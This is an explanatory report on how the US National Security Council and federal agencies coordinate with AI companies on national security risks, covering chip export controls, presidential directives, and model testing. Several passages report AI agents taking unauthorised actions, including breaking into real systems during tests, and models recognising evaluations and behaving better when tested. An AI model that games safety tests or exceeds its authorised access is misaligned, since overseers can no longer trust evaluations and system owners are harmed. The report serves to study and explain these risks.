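# How the US government and AI companies coordinate on national security risks, and the role of the National Security Council

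## What is the National Security Council, and which agencies deal with AI risk?

Private companies build the most capable AI models in the United States, and federal agencies have to judge the dangers those models pose to national security. The government does not build comparable models, so much of what the agencies know depends on access the companies choose to give. The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that advises the president on national security and coordinates the departments that work on it. AI policy needs this coordination because a single model can concern the agencies responsible for power grids, counterintelligence and nuclear weapons, and none of them can set policy for the others.

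### The council, its staff and its committees

Congress created the NSC in the National Security Act of 1947, which also set up the Central Intelligence Agency. During World War II, committees had multiplied, and many advised the president's advisers rather than the president, according to *The National Security Council* (2022), a background study by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office.

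The law, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, gives the council four functions. The council advises the president on how to fit domestic, foreign and military policy together, assesses the country's commitments and risks against its military power, and recommends policies on matters that several agencies share. It also coordinates the response to foreign influence campaigns, but "without assuming operational authority". None of these functions allows the council to make rules for companies, license products or fine anyone.

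President Trump set the National Security Council's current membership on 20 January 2025 in memorandum NSPM-1, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). The statutory members are the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and energy, and the director of the White House pandemic office. Trump added the attorney general, the interior secretary, his chief of staff and the national security adviser. The Director of National Intelligence, the CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally attend without a vote.

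This list leaves out, or only sometimes includes, some officials whose work matters for AI. The commerce secretary is not on it, although the Commerce Department houses the government's AI testing centre and its export-control bureau. The National Cyber Director, who heads a separate White House office for cybersecurity policy, is not on it either. The secretary of homeland security, whose department defends civilian networks, is a member only when the council meets as the Homeland Security Council, its other legal form. The national security adviser may invite any senior official to a meeting, and these three need an invitation whenever they are not members.

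"NSC" can mean the council, the officials who serve it, or the whole process the White House uses to settle disputes between agencies. The NSC staff, a mix of permanent employees and officials on loan from other agencies, does the daily work. The national security adviser runs the staff. The president picks the adviser without a Senate vote, and the adviser does not routinely testify to Congress. According to the Institute for Global Affairs' *Who’s Who on Trump’s National Security Council?*, the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House files. Outsiders therefore have few ways to find out what the staff discussed with an AI company.

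The NSC staff has grown and shrunk considerably. The Congressional Research Service found that it averaged about 50 people in the early 1990s and reached 300 to 400 by 2022, even though Congress had by then capped policy staff at 200. In May 2025, Trump and Marco Rubio set out to cut a staff of about 350 roughly in half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Rubio was still both national security adviser and secretary of state in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

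Three tiers of committees sit below the council. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, built this structure, and according to Lawfare's *Executive Branch Intelligence*, every administration since 1989 has used it.

A hypothetical case shows how a question moves up through the National Security Council. A company tells officials that its unreleased model can find unknown flaws in the software that water utilities run. The utilities want early access to the model so they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. The question is whether the government should help them get it and, if so, which utilities should have it.

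1. The question starts in a **Policy Coordination Committee**. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, and officials at about the rank of assistant secretary attend. The civilian cyber-defence agency might want hundreds of small utilities included, because their defences are the weakest. The intelligence agencies might want ten, because every extra user gives a foreign spy service another route to the model. The committee writes up the options.
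2. The **Deputies Committee** brings together the second-ranking officials of the departments. They check that the analysis is sound, and they can settle the matter themselves where that is appropriate.
3. Otherwise it goes to the **Principals Committee**, the cabinet-level tier, which the national security adviser chairs.
4. If the principals cannot agree, the full council takes the question, and the president decides.

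In the third step, under NSPM-1, the principals reach a decision only when every voting official present backs the same option or formally abstains. A single formal objection sends the question to the council. The principals also vote separately on whether the president needs to see the question, and one dissent in that vote also sends it to the council. As a result, only the president can overrule a cabinet secretary who objects to a decision on AI policy.

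Once the president approves a plan, it can go out to the agencies as a written directive. The working-level committee is then responsible for checking that the agencies carry it out.

This is the formal procedure, but a president can work around it. In 2026 AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, published a critique arguing that regular interagency meetings had slowed and that the NSC had lost both staff and expertise. Senior officials had dismissed such concerns, suggesting that there was little need for the process. AFSA's members have a stake in the process because they work in one of the departments it serves, but the staff cuts that Axios reported are consistent with the critique.

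### What a presidential directive can do

A presidential directive is a written instruction from the president to the agencies, and two kinds matter here. An executive order is normally public and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A national security memorandum goes to the departments that handle defence, intelligence and foreign affairs, and the president may keep all or part of it secret. New administrations often rename these memoranda. President Biden issued National Security Memoranda, including one on AI in 2024, and President Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs).

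Trump issued both an executive order and a national security memorandum in one week of June 2026. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity. It also addresses a question much like the one about the water utilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers and the government together select "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models. The order sets out tasks and deadlines but does not describe the meetings behind them, so it is unclear how many levels of NSC committees considered it. Three days later he issued NSPM-11, which covers the national security agencies' own use of AI.

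Presidents can issue and undo directives quickly. Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

They also bind agencies, not companies. A president can order an agency to use its existing powers, but the agency can compel a company only where Congress has authorised it to. Commerce's export-control bureau has such authority over technology that leaves the country, but the NSC staff has none. In Executive Order 14409, Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even without a legal obligation, a company may find a call from the White House hard to ignore, since the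 same government is a large customer and controls its exports.

### Frontier models and the risks they carry

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Because these models are general-purpose, they are difficult for a government organised by subject to deal with. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer on its user's behalf.

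Under Executive Order 14409, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities reach a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. Skill in biology or chemistry does not count towards the threshold, so a model that greatly helped someone planning a poisoning but was poor at hacking would not be covered, however advanced it was.

For most of the dangers below, officials try to measure *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what their existing tools allow. For example, a model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the book.

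**Cyberattack.** A model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them can help an attacker break into a bank or a power company. Defenders want the same skill because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Repairs can also cause disruption. The Hindustan Times article describes outages in 2026 at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches for weaknesses that AI had identified.

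**Biological and chemical weapons.** Much of the relevant science is in public journals, but most people lack the practical skill to work out why a culture died or a reaction failed, and what to try next. The worry is that a model could guide them through laboratory work as a patient expert would. This risk is hard to test because a model's correct answer does not prove that a novice could follow it in a laboratory.

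The main obstacle to building **nuclear weapons** is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to obtain and which a chatbot can't supply. A model would help most if a state or group already had a way to get the material but lacked design knowledge.

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights. A foreign government that stole these files would have the model's capabilities without paying to train it, and could remove the developer's safeguards. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump directed agencies in NSPM-11 to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

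**Systems acting outside their instructions.** Companies increasingly sell models as agents, which run programs and use websites as well as produce text. An agent given a legitimate task may take a step nobody authorised, such as accessing a computer without permission. This can happen without a malicious user, so the idea of uplift does not fit well. NSPM-11 also touches on this risk by requiring AI systems in national security use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

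The government gives some of these five more attention than others. The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as continuing a shift away from "AI safety", meaning building human values into systems, and towards security against outside threats, especially in cyberspace.

### Why each side needs the other

AI companies hold the models and employ the engineers who know how a model behaves when someone removes its safeguards, or how much more it can do with better tools. An agency that waits for the public release learns what a model can do on the same day as everyone else, including foreign intelligence services. The agencies also want these models for their own work, and NSPM-11 directs them to make the most advanced ones widely available to national security staff.

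The government contributes knowledge that companies cannot legally have. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. American law makes information about their design secret from the moment it exists, so a company cannot keep a set of correct answers to check its model's replies against. Someone with a security clearance has to judge whether the replies are dangerous or nonsense. Agencies also know which foreign groups are trying to break into AI companies, what methods those groups use, and where the government's own networks are weak.

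Sharing information carries risks for both companies and the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that join the voluntary framework may face probing questions about their training data and model design, and that federal systems holding these details would attract attackers.

### The main bodies

Most of the assignments below come from Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11. The testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and changed its name again in 2026, when its initials became CAISSI. Here, "CAISI" refers to the centre under all three names.

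| Body | Part in AI risk |
|---|---|
| NSC staff | Chairs the working-level committees, prepares options for the president and follows up his decisions |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House; advises on the threshold for covered frontier models |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Provides scientific advice; the president's science adviser is also consulted on the threshold |
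| National Security Agency (NSA), part of Defense | Gathers signals intelligence and protects classified networks; its director decides which models are covered frontier models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks; helps hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Hold the expertise on nuclear weapons; help companies secure data centres |
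| CAISI, part of Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements with companies |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce | Enforces export controls, including those on advanced chips |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair |
| Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) | Uses frontier models and defends military networks |
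| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies; chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force announced in October 2026 |

The order gives the Energy Department no task by name, which fits its focus on cyber capabilities.

The National Cyber Director's place in this table is likely to change. Congress created the office in 2021 to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*). On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that it would reorganise its cyber policy teams under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). The director's office is to become part of the new structure, but the announcement gave no completion date, according to a wire report in EdexLive, *White House plans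 cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported on 23 November that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was due to lead the office until the Senate voted on a permanent head.

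## What did the National Security Council do about AI before 2025?

The NSC staff's work on AI began with computer chips. In 2021 a handful of officials joined the Biden White House convinced that computing power would decide which country led in AI, and their first big project was to restrict which chips China could buy. The promises from AI companies, the reporting duty and the testing programme came later. Much of the public account of the staff's role comes from the officials themselves, who are proud of the work.

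### The chip controls

Tarun Chhabra, coordinator for technology and national security, led the technology team under Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). His Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls and on investment in sensitive technology. By February 2026 he was head of national security policy at Anthropic.

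Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, was the staff's director for technology and national security. He later moved to the office of the White House chief of staff as special adviser on AI, as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) records. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the document is the transcript of an interview with him.)

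Buchanan explained the group's reasoning in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview from late 2025. In 2020, researchers who later founded Anthropic published a paper showing mathematically how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. If that pattern held, a country that could not buy advanced chips in large numbers would struggle to train the best models. The United States and its allies dominated the design and production of those chips. Buchanan told a symposium that they should be careful where they sent the chips, as Combs (2025) reported in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*.

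This did not become policy until October 2022. The group, which also included Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins, first had to win over Sullivan and other senior staff, who were occupied mostly with the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and then get through the interagency process. Buchanan remembers someone in a meeting addressing him as "Professor Buchanan" and saying that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice. He thinks some of the delay was fair, since the government was about to cut China off from the products of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He wanted tougher controls than he got, but he accepts that Sullivan had to balance concerns that an AI specialist could ignore.

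The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the export controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI models and the equipment used to make those chips. The Netherlands and Japan, which also make that equipment, later adopted their own controls.

The written justification for the controls was about China's military, especially its nuclear weapons. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, pointed out that officials must give a legal justification for a rule but need not list every reason they had in mind. He asked whether frontier models had been one of them. Buchanan said he had long believed in the models' importance but would not speak for his colleagues. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the strategic importance of frontier AI as a larger,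 mostly unstated reason for the controls. If that is right, the NSC staff was already making policy about frontier models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The controls had gaps. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls took effect. Buchanan said a more aggressive option would have been to ban such equipment by applying American rules to foreign-made goods, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. He also wished the government had restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, earlier than December 2024. Commerce's enforcement bureau was chronically short of money, though he rejected the argument that this made the government incapable of running the policy.

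Sullivan still defended the controls in 2025, telling The Wire China that they should not be up for negotiation (*Walling Off China*, 2025). By then the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

### The company commitments of July 2023

The chip controls applied to hardware exports, so officials learned nothing from them about the models that American companies were building at home. The White House first approached that problem by asking the companies for voluntary commitments.

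In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to meet voluntary safety standards set by the White House, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023). Among other things, they promised to test their models for security risks before release and to protect the weights of unreleased models. By June 2024, 15 companies had agreed to the standards, Buchanan said in a podcast interview on Audioboom. He told CSIS that the G7 group of wealthy democracies had drawn heavily on these promises for its code of conduct for AI developers.

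It is unclear how much the NSC staff contributed to the negotiations. Buchanan had become special adviser only in June 2023, and the president's science adviser answered Fortune's questions about which promises had been hard to get. The negotiations look more like a project of the whole White House than one the NSC ran.

### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting duty

Biden added a legal obligation on 30 October 2023. Executive Order 14110 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security if misused.

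Each company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to say who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them. It had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government published testing guidance, that meant any tests the company had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events, or copy itself.

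Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to compel companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the act as a Cold War–era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

The order defined which models counted by the amount of computation that went into training them:

- The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetical step such as multiplying two numbers.
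- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.
- Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, housed in one data centre with very fast internal connections, had to report its location and total computing power.

A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach the figure for models, 10²⁶ operations, in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum, so an actual run would take longer.

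With a computing threshold, a company can report a model before building it, because it knows roughly how much computation it will use. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and a model just under the threshold could be better at hacking than one just over it. The 2026 test for a covered frontier model measures cyber capability directly, but officials can apply it only once there is a model to test. Biden meant his thresholds to apply only until the commerce secretary set lasting ones, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

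Companies had to inform the government but did not need its permission to train or release anything. In December 2024 Buchanan described the administration's approach to AI as non-regulatory. That description fits the voluntary testing agreements better than the order's reporting requirement, which was compulsory.

Under a different law, on national emergencies, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person using their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. He explained the measure to Congress in a message printed as *House Document 118-75*.

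The order gave Sullivan, the national security adviser, mostly coordinating tasks and no part in running the reporting requirement. He was to work with the White House budget office to coordinate agencies' efforts to make AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. He was also to receive reports on trials in which the defense and homeland security departments used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

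The national security adviser's largest task under Executive Order 14110 was in section 4.8. He and the deputy chief of staff for policy were to oversee an interagency process and send the president a draft national security memorandum on AI within 270 days, by 26 July 2024.

### NSM-25, duty by duty

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the resulting memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. The details below come from AGORA's copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which is part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

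Buchanan told CSIS that the memorandum was meant to address a problem with frontier AI, which the government understood much less and had much less power to shape than earlier revolutionary technologies. He said the government had understood and been able to shape technologies such as nuclear weapons and spaceflight because the Defense Department had paid for them.

Biden made CAISI the government's main contact for companies on voluntary testing before and after a model's release. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do. A senior official told CSIS that the memorandum served as the centre's "formal charter". OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

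CAISI was to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for the risk of models acting on their own. The Energy Department was to handle nuclear risk. Other agencies were to build classified tests in their own fields. Any agency that tested a model had to share its results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

The memorandum gives its deadlines as numbers of days, which the table converts into dates.

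| Duty | Responsible body | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group on buying AI for defence and intelligence | Defense Department, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 23 November 2024 |
| Form the AI National Security Coordination Group | Chief AI officers of eleven agencies | 8 December 2024 |
| Review whether intelligence priorities cover foreign threats to American AI | NSC staff, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 January 2025 |
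| Be able to run fast classified tests of models' help with cyberattacks | National Security Agency | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek the ability to run fast tests for nuclear and radiological risk | Energy Department, mainly its nuclear security agency | 21 February 2025 |
| Test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate | CAISI | 22 April 2025 |
| Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | Energy Department | 22 April 2025 |
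| Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological risk | Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI | 22 May 2025 |
| Start a pilot project with facilities for those tests | Energy Department | 21 July 2025 |
| Send the president a first report on test findings | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risk | 21 July 2025 |

The memorandum's wording is firmer on cyber risk than on chemical and biological risks. The NSA had four months to develop a working cyber test. For chemical and biological risks, the agencies had seven months to produce a plan, and the memorandum set no date for a finished test. Other countries could mistake such tests for weapons research, so Biden asked that the plan include safeguards against this.

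The Coordination Group brought together the chief AI officers of the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House budget office, and five intelligence bodies, including the CIA and the NSA. The officers from Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to co-chair it. The group was to align the agencies' rules for buying, approving and using AI on national security systems, the networks that handle military and intelligence work.

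Commerce was not a founding member of the Coordination Group, even though it housed the main contact for AI companies. It could join only if it also sat on the committee that sets security rules for national security systems. The group therefore dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI, while CAISI and the testing agencies were responsible for evaluating the companies' new models.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

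CAISI gathered the testing agencies into a group of their own on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it as the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of Commerce that houses CAISI.)

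CAISI chaired the taskforce. Its first members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its civilian cyber-defence agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency

The NSC was not a member. The agencies were to pool their experts and equipment, develop new test methods, assess risks jointly and run red-team exercises. Their work would cover nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

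One of the laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), sent research psychologist Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas, the head of its generative AI investment, to the taskforce. Baweja said the taskforce would let specialists evaluate models before companies deployed them.

There is little public evidence of what this produced. NIST updated its announcement in May 2026 to say that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, but the announcement lists no completed tests, benchmarks or risk assessments. Some of the work may be classified. The growth does show that the taskforce outlasted the administration that created it.

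### Decisions, meetings and deadlines

The president made the biggest decisions himself, after the NSC process had prepared them. The clearest example of a decision by one of the council's own committees is the framework for how national security agencies use AI. In NSM-25, Biden required the Deputies Committee to approve this companion framework, which the White House published the same day. It prohibits some uses of AI, such as removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons.

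Much of the rest of the national security adviser's role was to convene agencies and read their reports. NSM-25 directed him to gather agencies to discuss faster visas for foreign specialists, and to hold a meeting at least once a year to reconcile the departments' rules on using AI. CAISI and the Energy Department would send their yearly reports to the president through him.

In September 2024 the White House chief of staff, the head of the National Economic Council and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan invited the heads of AI companies, chipmakers, data-centre builders and electric utilities to discuss what was holding up construction. Buchanan told CSIS that the White House then helped to speed up permits. In January 2025 Biden issued another executive order on AI, which cited Executive Order 14110 and NSM-25 on the need for a competitive AI industry (Federal Register, 2025).

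The agencies did the technical and legal work. Commerce wrote the export rules and was responsible for the reporting requirement, and the testing bodies had to build their own tests. The work also required people who understood the technology, and Buchanan thinks the government hired more than a thousand of them in 2023 and 2024.

He also says that the administration completed every task in Executive Order 14110 on time. He took part in that work, and his claim is hard to check. For example, Sullivan had to submit a draft of the memorandum by 26 July 2024. Biden signed the final version 90 days after that deadline, but the signing date doesn't show when Sullivan submitted the draft.

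Only two of NSM-25's deadlines, the first two in the table, fell before Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and it is unclear whether the agencies met either. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after the inauguration, and all the testing deadlines came after that. CAISI had started early, however. Buchanan said in December 2024 that it had already received one OpenAI system before release.

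The instruction behind the reporting duty fell when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, but he left NSM-25 in place until June 2026.

### Did the memorandum slow agencies down?

Biden's officials said his memorandum NSM-25 would "galvanize" the government's use of AI, according to *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024). When Trump replaced it with NSPM-11, he wrote that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption".

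The argument that the policy was a burden rests mainly on the companion framework. Before an agency used AI for a "high-impact" purpose, it had to weigh the benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data, test the system, look for unlawful bias and train the people who would oversee it. It also had to keep a yearly inventory of such uses. An intelligence office that wanted a new tool quickly could reasonably see these requirements as delay.

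Sullivan argued that rules would speed up adoption, because officials are slower to try a system when they are unsure whether it is safe. CSIS added that civil servants fear that unknowingly breaking a rule would hurt their careers, so a clear list of banned and permitted uses can make them bolder. The framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive the safeguards if they would seriously obstruct critical work, but the officer had to make the decision personally and review every waiver each year.

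The charge is hard to test. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to put the safeguards in place, so any delay the safeguards caused would have come mostly under Trump. Many of the obstacles were also older than the memorandum. CSIS noted that agencies had struggled for years to reform how they hire specialists and buy software.

Michael Horowitz, a defence official under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" between Biden's and Trump's AI policies for national security agencies (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He argues that both presidents wanted faster adoption and held human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI. He helped make Biden's defence policy, so he may be inclined to see continuity.

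His co-author, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a larger difference in testing. He writes that Biden sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, whereas Trump has the national security agencies do their own testing and write the requirements into contracts. That contrast holds for tests of the dangers a new model poses to the public, but it is weaker for systems the agencies buy for themselves, because NSM-25 had already excluded those from CAISI's work and left each agency to evaluate the systems it planned to use.

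## How do agencies test an AI model for national security risks?

An assessment starts from one harmful act and one kind of person who might attempt it, because testers cannot measure danger in general. Testers then try to find out how much the model would help that person. CAISI still handles cyber, chemical and biological risks (NIST, 2026). The Energy Department handles nuclear risk through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to *AI*, the department's web page on its security work.

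American agencies publish little about their tests of American models. The best-documented examples come from a British government institute, a private research group, Anthropic, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

### From a threat to a repair

Suppose officials worry that a criminal group with ordinary computing skills could use a new model to break into a water company's office network. The threat scenario sets out who the attackers are, what they already know and what they can afford. These details matter because a model that turns a beginner into a passable hacker may be little help to a foreign intelligence service.

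Next, the testers decide which version of the model to request. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they add separate programs, called system-level safeguards, that block dangerous requests and answers. Switching those programs off brings testers closer to the most the model can do, which is what matters if someone steals the weights. Leaving them on shows what an ordinary customer could get out of the model.

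CAISI tested both ability and safeguards for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. It used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without system-level safeguards to measure ability, and the public versions to measure the safeguards. The models' own training to refuse stayed in place, so refusals could still have lowered some ability scores. Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without system-level safeguards, which is one reason agencies depend on the companies' cooperation.

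The testers then choose tasks. Written questions take the least work, since a program or another model can grade hundreds of them. A simulated computer network takes longer to build, but testers can use it to see whether a model can carry out a whole operation. A trial with human volunteers comes closest to real use but can take months.

Testers also need something to compare a score with. For cyber tasks, they often estimate how long a human expert would need, which gives an idea of how much skilled labour the model could replace. To measure uplift, they instead need to compare two similar groups of people, one with the model and one with only the tools they already had.

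Before the test begins, the agency should set the threshold at which a result would count as dangerous. If officials set it afterwards, they can choose one that gives the answer they wanted.

Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer and to other agencies. The developer can train the model to refuse more requests, add a filter, or limit who may use it. Some cyber risks also require fixes outside the model, which the owners of the flawed software have to make themselves. The testers should then repeat the assessment and include some harmless requests, because a filter that blocks a criminal group might also block a water company's security staff.

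### Secret tests and harmless stand-ins

Some tests have to be secret because the questions or answers would help an attacker. For example, an answer key for questions about weapon design would include information on how to design a weapon. Agencies may also want to hide what they know about a foreign group's methods, or the score at which they start to worry, since publishing it could show attackers which models were worth stealing.

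Another reason to keep tests secret, even when the questions are harmless, is that developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then overstates its ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale and CAISI had just released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that they withhold from developers. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the questions cover knowledge with both good and bad uses.

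Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even questions they had labelled as potentially dangerous. These results are better evidence about safeguards than about uplift, because DualChem tests models, not the people using them.

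In biology, researchers can run trials safely and publish the results by testing people on a harmless task that requires many of the same skills as working with dangerous material. People who cannot grow healthy cells or produce a harmless virus would probably fail with a dangerous one. Success is harder to interpret, because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, find a laboratory and avoid being caught.

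A model can recognise a test despite secrecy and the use of stand-ins. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that in Chinese models this "evaluation awareness" had risen within months from near zero to almost the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers will overestimate how safely it behaves in ordinary use.

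### A simulated attack on a company network

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that works closely with CAISI, built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". The exercise begins after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. The attacker then needs 32 steps to go from surveying the network to controlling all of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

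Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The institute and CAISI later ran the same exercise on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It finished one attempt in ten, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

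Ten attempts are few. If a model finished 3 of 10, its true success rate, the share it would finish over a very large number of attempts, could be well above or below 30 percent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of attempts, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

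For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10, the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

If an agency treated a model as dangerous when it could finish this attack at least half the time, neither result would settle the question, because the intervals for both versions of Mythos Preview include 50 percent. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 percent would finish three or fewer of its ten attempts about 17 percent of the time, and the agency could wrongly judge it safe. Running 100 attempts would make the estimate much more precise. With 30 successes, the interval would narrow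 to about 22 to 40 percent, clearly below the threshold.

The apparent improvement between April and May is also uncertain from these counts alone. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37 percent of the time. Results on a second network, "Cooling Tower", make a real improvement more likely. The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts on it, while the earlier version had not completed it.

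Counting the steps a model completes gives testers more information from the same number of attempts, because a run that stops at step 31 got much further than one that stops at step 5. Testers have to explain how they draw conclusions from such results, and NIST argues in its publication AI 800-3 that they should explicitly adopt a statistical model to do it.

The result also depends on how long the testers let a model work. The British institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. A threshold based on this exercise would therefore need to include the token limit as well as the score.

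Real companies would usually be harder to attack than the simulated network, where the model faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. AI agents have since broken into real systems during tests that went wrong, but these incidents were not controlled measurements of what a model can do.

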